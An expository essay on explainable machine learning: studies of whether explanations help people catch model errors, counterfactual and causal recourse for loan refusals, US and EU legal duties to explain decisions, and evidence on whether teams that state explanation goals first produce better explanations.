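### What helps people notice mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that showing people how a model works can backfire. In four experiments with 3,800 people, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, and both versions predicted the same prices for nearly all the apartments.

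People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. In the first experiment, they reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature version. But they did not follow it more closely, even though following it exactly would have made them more accurate on ordinary apartments.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

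The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people rather than persuaded them. In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out apartments with unusual features, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. A lender that gives its loan officers a readable scorecard could use both methods. Officers could judge each applicant first, and the software could flag applicants who differ from those the scorecard was built on.

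Sources were the most effective aid in the Theta experiment. They increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, although people clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. Many participants wrote that they changed their answer when a source contradicted Theta. Some also said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so invented or irrelevant ones might not help.

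People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. A better writer would also have removed the contradictions, making the wrong answers more convincing and their errors harder to spot.

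An explanation can also admit doubt. Steyvers and colleagues found that when the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low, people were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Knowing that the model is probably wrong is of limited use to someone who doesn't know the right answer either.

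Bansal and colleagues found a similar limit when they had the model also argue for its second choice whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with its doubtful answers less often, but people's overall accuracy did not improve. OpenAI went further by training a model to write solutions that a weaker model can verify, which gives people steps they can check. This training made the model somewhat less accurate.

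Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six remaining law students ask questions about the bail model, such as how it treated defendants of different races, instead of reading a single explanation. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish a rate, but the same surrogate method that had hidden the model's use of race could reveal it when students chose the questions.

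## Can advice a person can act on also be the true reason?

Few people can question a model the way those law students did. An applicant who is refused a loan usually gets one letter, and the lender must choose whether to give the reason for the refusal, advice on getting a different answer, or both. Counterfactual explanations seem to remove that choice by giving both in one sentence, such as "You would have got the loan if your account had been two years old."

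### The smallest change that flips the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the idea into a search. The program holds the model fixed and looks for an altered input *x*′ that minimises

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

Here *x* is the person's real data, *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the altered data and *y*′ is the output the person wanted. The first term penalises missing that output, and the second penalises straying from the real data. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to *y*′. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, then add up the results. Measuring distance this way tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

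Our 23-year-old applicant would be approved if they were 25, or if their account were two years old instead of one. The explainer reports whichever change is smaller relative to the typical variation among the lender's customers. If that variation is 10 years for age and 4 years for account history, the change in age has a distance of 2/10, or 0.2, and the change in account history has a distance of 1/4, or 0.25, so the explainer reports age. If account history typically varied by 8 years, its distance would be 1/8, or 0.125, and the explainer would report account history instead. The reported reason would change because the other customers were different, even though the model and the applicant were the same.

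Each statement is true but gives only half the reason. Either change alone is sufficient for approval, so neither is necessary. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing explainers produce one family of sufficient reasons for individual cases.

Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test score. When the distance measure ignored how much each feature varies, one student's counterfactual required a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With the adjusted distance, the changes looked sensible. Among the five example students, the nearest counterfactual with an average prediction changed race to white for both Black students and left it unchanged for the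 three white students, although the network used race for everyone. A counterfactual that changes race therefore shows that the decision depended on it, but race may also have mattered when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

### Leaving out what people can't change

Nobody can act on advice to be older or white. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore restrict the search to actions a person could take:

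minimise cost(*a*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approval and *a* in *A*(*x*).

The action *a* is a list of changes, and *A*(*x*) is the set of actions open to this person. Age stays fixed, education level can only rise, and the number of credit cards must be whole. The output is a "flipset", a list of alternative actions that would each reverse the decision.

With age held fixed, only our applicant's account history can change, so the advice is to keep the account open for another year. A lender that refuses everyone with an account under two years old, whatever their age, would give this applicant the same advice. The applicant could not tell from the two letters that only one of the lenders treats young people differently. Ustun and colleagues accept this limit and state that such actions do not reflect the principal reasons for a prediction.

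Sometimes the true reason is something the person cannot change. If a lender refused everyone under 25, a search for actions that would get a younger applicant approved would find none. For linear models, the method of Ustun and colleagues can prove that no such action exists, whereas other methods may have failed to find one that does. The proof is very useful to an auditor, though it doesn't help the applicant.

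They also used the search to check whole models. On credit card records from 30,000 people, they increased a penalty that makes a model use fewer features. The error rate hardly changed, but some people lost every route to approval. Among those who still had one, the median person had to move some feature by at least 39 percentiles, up from 20. They traced the missing routes to a feature that recorded whether someone had *ever* defaulted, which a developer could replace with one that records recent defaults. In another experiment, they trained a model on data without anyone under 35. The median young adult then needed a shift of 66 percentiles, compared with 14 when the data included young people.

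### Realistic changes and what the model has learned

A change can be possible and still make no sense. In that second experiment, the changes listed in one 28-year-old's flipset included having one more payment 60 to 89 days late. Many researchers therefore require the altered person to resemble real people who got the desired outcome, often by using a second model that has learned what real cases look like.

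Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, point out that the second model may then shape the explanation more than the model being explained. They used three methods to turn a handwritten nine into a seven. Wachter's method produced an image that still looked like the original nine, although the classifier labelled it a seven with high confidence. REVISE, which uses a second model, produced a much more convincing seven. Both images flip the output, so the usual test of faithfulness doesn't distinguish them.

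The researchers propose a stricter test. They generate artificial cases from the model by starting with random inputs and repeatedly adjusting them to raise the model's score for the desired outcome. A counterfactual is faithful if it is close to these cases and realistic if it is close to real ones. Their method, ECCCo, steers the search towards inputs that the model associates with the desired outcome. The table shows average distances on California housing data, where lower is better.

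| Model being explained | Method | Distance from real cases | Distance from the model's own cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural networks | Wachter | 1.13 | 4.04 |
| | REVISE | 0.58 | 3.96 |
| | ECCCo | 1.94 | 3.69 |
| Networks also trained to generate realistic data | Wachter | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| | REVISE | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| | ECCCo | 0.69 | 1.40 |

With ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were about 7% closer than REVISE's to cases generated by the model, but more than three times as far from real ones. With networks that had learned what real data look like, the two methods nearly tied. Realism and faithfulness therefore conflict mainly when the model hasn't learned this well. ECCCo's lead on faithfulness is partly built in, because its search optimizes nearly the same thing that the score measures.

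A loan applicant can ignore most of this conflict, because a realistic change that flips the decision gets them the loan, whatever else the model associates with approval. An unrealistic counterfactual is more useful to a developer, because it is a sign that the model would approve applicants who could not exist. Altmeyer and colleagues also found that realistic and faithful counterfactuals tend to be further from the person's present situation, so acting on them takes more effort.

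### When one change causes another

The searches so far change some features and hold the rest still, which people can rarely do. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that approves a loan when

salary + 5 × bank balance

reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people save 30% of what they earn. Each extra dollar of salary then adds a dollar directly and 5 × $0.30 through savings, or $2.50 in all, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. The counterfactual asked for $25,000.

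Advice can also fail when following it changes another feature the model uses. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) consider a model that uses income and length of employment. Someone who follows the advice to earn more by changing jobs resets their length of employment and may be refused again. Waiting for a raise instead improves both features, so the person might need a smaller raise than the letter stated.

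Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the listed features is guaranteed to produce the predicted result only if those features affect no others. They propose searching instead for the easiest set of actions, and working out all the consequences of each action before running the model. This requires a causal model, which specifies what affects what and by how much. Wachter and colleagues had deliberately avoided causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to the public. The better advice is also a less faithful description of the lender's model, since a raise of $10,000 is enough only because of how people save.

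### Approval without improvement

Advice that gets an applicant a loan may not make them any better at repaying it. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish *acceptance*, a change in the model's output, from *improvement*, a change in the real condition the model is meant to predict. In their example, a hospital screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms, and a visitor who takes cough drops may be let in while still being just as infectious.

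Their method recommends only actions that are likely to bring improvement, and derives acceptance from that. If an action brings improvement with probability γ, and the decision-maker accepts anyone whose estimated probability of a good outcome exceeds *t*, then

probability of acceptance ≥ (γ − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*),

provided that the estimates are right on average after people have acted. With γ at 95% and *t* at 50%, at least 90% get accepted.

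The researchers tested this on simulated data, where they knew the true causes. In one simulation, an employer predicted programming skill partly from activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Standard counterfactuals, and the causal method of Karimi and colleagues, recommended that applicants add more contributions to their profiles. Almost nobody who followed that advice became a better programmer. The new method recommended a degree or work experience, which takes far more effort. But other models of similar accuracy, trained on the same data, seldom accepted people who had only added contributions, while they accepted those who had become better programmers about as often as the original model did.

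That matters because lenders retrain their models. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. In their model, if a feature affects no others, the best action for a person is to change it by

κ × weight ÷ (2 × cost),

where the weight is how much the feature counts in the score, and κ sets how strongly people respond. Doubling the weight on the number of cards therefore doubles the number of dummy cards. The lender then finds that cards no longer predict repayment, retrains, and makes the old advice worthless. Avasarala and colleagues look for a model that stays the same after people have responded to it and the lender has retrained. They prove that repeated retraining leads to one if people respond weakly enough. In their tests on credit data, taking causes into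 account gave people less incentive to game the score.

This approach changes the model as well as the advice. König and colleagues prefer to leave gameable features in the model, since these can be good predictors, and to change only the advice. Both approaches depend on causal knowledge that few lenders have. Our lender may know that people with older accounts repay more often, but not whether another year with the account would make this applicant more likely to repay. If it wouldn't, following the advice gets the applicant a loan they are still likely to default on. Ustun and colleagues warn that such advice can harm the person who follows it.

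König and colleagues conclude that contesting a decision and obtaining recourse are separate goals. An explanation for contesting a decision has to reflect the model's own reasons, while advice on recourse has to reflect how the world works, including causes that the model ignores. They would also give people who want to challenge a decision counterfactuals that nobody can act on, such as "if your country of origin were different, your predicted risk would have been lower".

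### Who chooses which reasons to disclose?

Barocas and colleagues compare counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that American lenders must give when they refuse credit. Both name a few features and withhold the rest, but they can name different ones. Suppose an applicant misses a lender's pass mark by 8 points. An old bankruptcy lowered their score by 40 points and a high card balance lowered it by 10. The bankruptcy is the principal reason, but paying off the card is the easiest way to pass. If the lender's letter mentions only the card, it gives good advice but suggests that the applicant controlled the outcome. Mentioning only the bankruptcy is more honest about what dominated the decision, but it may discourage someone who could qualify next month.

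The official interpretation of the American rules suggests two ways to find the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The scorecard version of our lender's rules shows how much this choice can matter. In it, youth and a new account each add one point, and two points mean refusal. Suppose 100 people only just passed, 60 with their single point for age and 40 with it for account history. Of all 1,000 applicants, 15% have the age point and 20% have the history point. The refused 23-year-old has both points.

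| Comparison group | Applicant's excess for age | Applicant's excess for history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed | 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 | 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 | Account history |
| All applicants | 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 | Age |

The lender can list both factors when there are only two, but when there are 50 and room to list only four, the choice of comparison can determine whether age appears.

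The lender makes other choices that applicants never see, such as which outcome the advice should aim for. Advice that secures a loan at a high interest rate may be more profitable for the lender but may not help an applicant who wants a low rate. Barocas and colleagues see no easy way to avoid leaving these choices to the lender. To tailor its advice, the lender would have to learn about the applicant's health, family and plans, which would reduce the applicant's privacy. Offering many counterfactuals lets applicants choose for themselves, but enough counterfactuals would reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

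### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Barocas and colleagues explain that the lender must disclose the actual reasons and may not leave out any principal factor, even if applicants can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Lenders usually give at most four reasons. They don't have to explain how a factor counted, so "length of residence" is acceptable, although "too short a period of residence" would be more helpful. Congress hoped that the notices would teach people how to qualify, but the rule prioritizes faithfulness and doesn't require advice.

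The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, said in guidance in 2022 and 2023 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from the duty to give specific reasons. It added that a lender can't tick the closest reason on the sample form if it wasn't the real one. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but that duty comes from the Act and the regulation, not from guidance.

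Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice has since interpreted the article more broadly, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). Because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025).

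The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision", and a complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that a counterfactual might be enough, telling the person how far changes in their personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or supervisory authority to assess, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains.

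The judgment prioritizes the ability to contest a decision, which requires an explanation that is both intelligible and faithful. A counterfactual chosen only because the applicant can act on it would probably not meet this requirement, since it can hide the fact that age affected the decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. The GDPR article mainly covers decisions made without human involvement, so Article 86 is most useful where a loan officer makes the decision with a model's help. Even then, a credit score can itself count as a decision made without human involvement if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according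 to a report on a 2023 judgment by Mondaq, a legal news site.

Krutský, Němeček and colleagues note in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* that lawyers dispute whether the Act requires explainability methods at all. Their guide to choosing a method treats faithfulness as essential in every case. They assume that a person affected by a decision mainly wants to change the outcome, so they add that explanations for that person should be easy to understand and actionable. This loosely fits Article 86, which requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision, whether or not anyone can change them. The Act's preamble presents the explanation as a basis for exercising one's rights.

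Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules on high-risk systems, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the delayed rules. But those rules include the provisions that define a high-risk system, so in late 2026 a lender could argue that the right does not yet cover anything.

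| Rule | What the person must receive | Goal it puts first |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | The specific principal reasons for the refusal | Faithfulness about the main factors |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | An intelligible account of how the system used their data | Being able to understand and contest the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | A clear account of how the decision came about |

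None of the three demands the complete reproduction of a model that Rao's theorem concerns, and none of them requires advice.

### One letter for all three

A lender that operates on both sides of the Atlantic could probably satisfy all three rules with one letter to our applicant:

> Our automated system refused your application because you are under 25 and your account is less than two years old. With the same debts, you would have been approved if you were 25 or if your account were two years old. Your debts did not count against you. If you keep your account open for another year and keep your debts at or below 40% of your assets, our current system will approve you.

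The first paragraph gives the principal reasons, the system's role and the effect of different data. An applicant who wants to complain about age discrimination can use it. The second paragraph gives the advice. Ustun and colleagues similarly suggested adding a flipset to the reasons in the American notice, rather than replacing them.

The letter is short because the model has two rules. A lender whose model uses hundreds of features would have to select the main reasons, show how the data affected the result without overwhelming the reader, and search separately for advice. The more the features interact, the less likely it is that anyone could judge whether the decision was fair from four reasons and a few counterfactuals.

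The advice also depends on "our present system", which the lender may retrain before the year is up. Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that anyone who makes the change gets the loan. König and colleagues object that if the change doesn't improve the person's ability to repay, the promise commits the lender to a decision it knows is wrong. They ask for advice that either stays valid indefinitely or has a clear expiry date. Our applicant needs at least a year, so a lender that can't guarantee its rules for that long should say so in the letter.

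## Does stating the goal first lead to better explanations?

The letter to the refused applicant works because its author knew that the applicant might want to complain as well as reapply. People who want designers to state a goal first expect such foresight to help in general. They claim both that different tasks need different explanations and that teams produce better explanations when they state a goal before building an explainer. These claims need separate evidence. Even if tasks do differ in what they need, writing down a goal may not help, because competent developers may already have the task in mind and others may never check whether they met the goal they wrote.

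### Do different tasks need different explanations?

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*. They gave all participants explanations in the same format, a score for each feature, and varied only the properties of the scores. Participants answered questions about the health of imaginary aliens, so medical knowledge couldn't help them. After ten practice cases with the right answers, each person worked through 30 more with one kind of explanation: faithful, short (few nonzero scores), robust (nearly the same for similar aliens), or both short and robust. The researchers made each kind as faithful as its other constraints allowed.

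Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks, which left about ten people for each combination of task and explanation.

| Task | All participants | Top half of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Did the doctor use a forbidden trait? | Faithful beat the other three kinds | Faithful beat the other three kinds |
| Would a changed measurement raise the risk score? | Robust clearly beat only short | Robust beat the other three kinds |
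| Is the alien healthy? | Faithful clearly beat only short and robust | Faithful also beat robust |
| The same, under time pressure | No clear differences | Short beat faithful |

The forbidden-trait task, a simple kind of audit, gave the strongest result and the one that is easiest to understand. The trait often had only a small effect on the diagnosis, so a short explanation could give it a score of zero. One participant noticed that the score was zero even in practice cases where the doctor had used the trait, and began to doubt the explanations.

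The evidence on what-if questions is weaker. Robust explanations clearly beat faithful ones only in the top half of each group, which the researchers picked by scores on the test itself, though Tadesse and colleagues cite the result as showing that robust explanations are better for such questions. This selection makes chance differences look more certain than they are. Suppose two groups of ten are equally good. The chance that the best five in the first group all outscore everyone in the second is about 1.6%, but a test that treats the best five of each group as ordinary samples puts it at 0.4%. The participants' notes also suggest a different reason for the advantage. Robust explanations hardly changed from one alien to the next, so some people ignored them and worked out the pattern from the practice cases.

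Nofshin and colleagues first ran the tasks on simulated users (small decision trees), then gave real people only combinations in which one kind of explanation had helped the simulated users more. This is a sensible way to find effects with few participants, but it can't show how often the choice of explanation matters with real models.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested existing explanation methods on real image classifiers. The study recruited 1,150 people and analysed the results of about 240 in each of three experiments. Participants studied 15 images in three batches, along with the classifier's outputs and, in most groups, heat maps. After each batch, they predicted the outputs for seven new images without heat maps. The table shows the average percentage they got right with no explanation and with three of the six methods.

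| What the classifier did | No explanation | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told huskies from wolves by the background | 61.6 | 82.5 | 74.0 | 65.6 |
| Sorted leaves that laypeople can't tell apart by shape | 75.2 | 82.6 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| Confused two species of fox | 59.9 | 53.7 | 55.6 | 60.0 |

Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions, best revealed the classifier's reliance on backgrounds. Saliency, which scores single pixels, barely helped with that but did well on the leaf task. The leaf scores are too close to rank the three methods, though, and a designer who always used SmoothGrad would have helped people with both tasks.

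None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that heat maps show which parts of an image a classifier uses, but not which features of those parts matter. When an ear is highlighted, for example, people can't tell whether its point or its width mattered. If that is the reason, a designer who knows the task still won't find a heat map that works, but may realise that the task needs another kind of explanation.

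The researchers also found that the usual deletion test of faithfulness did not predict which methods would help people. The main experiments measured the complexity of heat maps by compressing them as JPEG files, and simpler maps were associated with clearly better predictions only for huskies and wolves. These experiments did not measure smoothness, although Tadesse and colleagues cite the work as evidence that people detect bias better with smooth explanations than with faithful ones.

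Opinions about which properties matter also vary with the task. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 people with investing experience to rate the importance of 12 criteria from 1 to 5. They rated faithfulness at 4.66 and ease of understanding at 3.60 for audits, compared with 4.10 and 4.24 for finding out what a system can do. The rating for completeness fell from 4.28 for audits to 3.34 for help with decisions. Faithfulness scored above 4 for every use, so the purpose mostly changed how much people cared about other properties.

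The evidence therefore supports the claim that different tasks need explanations with different properties, most clearly for audits. It doesn't yet give designers a reliable list of which properties suit which task.

### Do teams that state a goal do better?

None of these three studies compared teams that stated a goal with teams that did not, and neither did the surveys that Moshkovitz and colleagues reported at ICML. Naveed and colleagues came closer in their fake-review study. They stated goals for their written explanations, which shoppers preferred to standard highlights, but the two kinds of explanation described different classifiers. Indirect evidence comes from cases where someone sets a clear task for methods that researchers built with other aims.

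*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) did this for steering, which here means getting a language model to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. Another language model gave each answer three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made it zero.

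| Method | How it steers the model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tells the model in words to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights on example answers | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one internal direction for both detecting and adding the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average activity on texts with the concept, minus the average on texts without it | 0.239 |
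| Sparse autoencoder | Strengthens the feature labelled with the concept | 0.165 |
| Supervised steering vector | Learns a direction that makes the example answers more likely | 0.026 |

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to reconstruct a model's activity, not to steer it, and the ones tested on a shared steering task steered poorly. But training a method to steer did not guarantee success either. The supervised steering vector was trained directly on examples of the desired answers and came last. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues developed for the benchmark's two tasks, did far better. The stated task was most useful for showing which methods worked.

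Difference in means did best on the benchmark's other task, detecting whether a text contained a concept. Using labelled examples to choose the autoencoder's features raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 (guessing gives 0.5), but their steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. This is further evidence that a method can succeed at one task without succeeding at another.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebutted the verdict on autoencoders. They chose and labelled features by how well they matched topic tags on posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. For several sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had, but below prompting. The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoders, because they kept only the best 50 matches and prompting also scored higher on their simpler topics. Still, the shared task helped them show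 that poor feature labels had probably caused part of the original failure.

### When a test stands in for the real task

A team that states its goal must still test whether its explanations meet it, and testing them on the real task is often too slow or expensive. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Researchers therefore use stand-ins, such as asking people to predict a model's outputs. In the 2020 paper *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems*, Buçinca and colleagues warned that results on such tasks are a poor guide to success on real ones. In Liao and colleagues' summary, these tasks don't capture what users need explained or how they process explanations.

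A loan officer who has memorised the lender's two rules can predict every refusal without knowing which refused applicants would have repaid. For decisions like these, Liao and colleagues suggest testing whether people can tell from the explanation when a prediction is uncertain. The alien audit is also simpler than a real one, because participants only had to check the score of one named trait. A real auditor may face a model that doesn't use race itself but uses facts closely correlated with it.

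Automatic judges can mislead in the same way. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that matched the requested topic or came close to it, but the language model judging them gave them a score of zero for concept inclusion. A team that optimised its method for that judge's scores would have been fitting the method to some of the judge's mistakes.

### Several readers, and needs that change

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2025), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed twenty finance professionals, including developers, managers and executives. They asked each to rank accuracy (mostly predictive accuracy), ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to explain the order. The explanations mattered more than the rankings, since some people ranked compliance low only because they took it for granted.

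Most interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system had to meet first. Ease of understanding then decided whether colleagues would use the system, while cost and speed limited what was feasible. These priorities work more like hard limits than weights, since no amount of clarity would make up for breaking the law. A team that writes down only its main goal may therefore leave out conditions that everyone assumes. The conditions also vary from place to place. Most interviewees worked for European institutions, and one under a weaker regime said that regulators there seldom asked how a model worked.

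Different readers within one bank needed different explanations. A data scientist showed SHAP charts to business colleagues, who couldn't follow them because they were used to the coefficients of simple formulas. The data scientist had to translate the charts by sorting features by whether their effect was linear, inverse or complex. Another interviewee, who certifies AI systems, described giving customers a simple reason, such as a low balance, and auditors a more technical record of the earlier steps.

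Separate explanations solve much of this problem, as they did for the auditor and the refused applicant, but someone has to check each one against the model. One interviewee used language models to put Shapley values into plain words, but Evite and colleagues warn that such text can sound right without being faithful.

The alternative is to show everyone several explanations at once. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that combines a model's rules with scores from three feature attribution methods, so that users can see where they disagree. Three specialists tried it and found it useful, but the one without a background in explainable AI had more trouble connecting the rules to the scores. Three people are too few to judge the design, but this difficulty is to be expected when one display has to serve both experts and newcomers.

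Needs also change once a system is in use. While a system was still in development, one interviewee was happy to start a job in the evening and read the results the next morning. But another said that staff would rather do the typing themselves than wait an hour for a deployed tool. A goal written at the start can therefore become outdated.

The obvious remedy is periodic review. One bank in the study already checks its models every quarter, and it could test the explanations on users at the same time. A lender should also review the explanations whenever it retrains the model or gives them to a new group of readers. The risk is that a team will change its goal to fit whatever its explainer achieves. Keeping a record of the old goal and its test result would make this easy to spot. Evite and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators could require firms to document how they balance the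 needs of different readers, and to justify these choices in advance.

### When the stated goal is the wrong one

A clear goal can also make a bad explainer more effective. Suppose a developer wanted to raise trust in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail model, which used race and gender. A surrogate that hid the use of race and gender would have met that goal better than an explanation that showed the model's real rules. Appropriate reliance is a better goal because persuading people to accept wrong outputs counts against the explainer.

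Well-meaning experts can still choose badly for users. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, experts rated personalisation at 3.14 out of 5, second to last among the 12 criteria, but people with investing experience rated it at 3.88. A designer who consulted only experts would probably have left personalisation out of the goal. Asking users helps only partly, since what people say they want may not help them decide well.

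Requiring a minimum level of faithfulness, whatever the goal, would limit the damage, but an overall score is not enough, because the misleading bail surrogates would easily have passed. The short explanations in the alien experiment were as faithful as their length allowed, and they still hid the forbidden trait. The minimum should therefore apply to the conclusions readers are likely to draw. For the bail model, the developer would have to check whether readers could tell that race and gender affected its outputs. This check still requires the developer to know who will read the explanation and what they will use it to decide.

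### An experiment on teams

To test whether stating a goal first helps, researchers would have to randomise teams rather than explanations. They could give 72 small teams the same lending model and two weeks to explain it to applicants, loan officers and auditors. Half the teams, chosen at random, would start by writing down what each audience has to decide and what would count as success. The others would spend the same time on a technical plan, so that extra preparation alone could not explain a difference.

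Half the teams in each group would also have to test their explanations on a few users and revise them before submitting. This would separate the effect of stating a goal from the effect of testing. This matters because many practitioners in the ICML survey had goals but did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

The organisers would fix the final tasks in advance and keep the details secret. New applicants would choose what to do before reapplying, loan officers would look for wrong refusals, and auditors would look for an age rule the organisers had planted. None of them would know how the team that produced their explanation had worked. Each team's score would be the percentage of its users who succeeded.

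If scores varied between teams with a standard deviation of 15 points, comparing 36 teams with 36 others would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. The study would need about four times as many teams to detect that a written goal helps by 10 points more when teams also test. The organisers could then retrain the model and ask every team to update its explanations, to see whether a written goal helps a team adapt or keeps it following an outdated plan.

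If the teams that wrote down goals scored higher, with or without testing, that would be direct evidence for the goal-first proposal. If testing raised scores and writing down a goal added nothing, requiring developers to test their explanations on users would make more sense than requiring them to state a goal.
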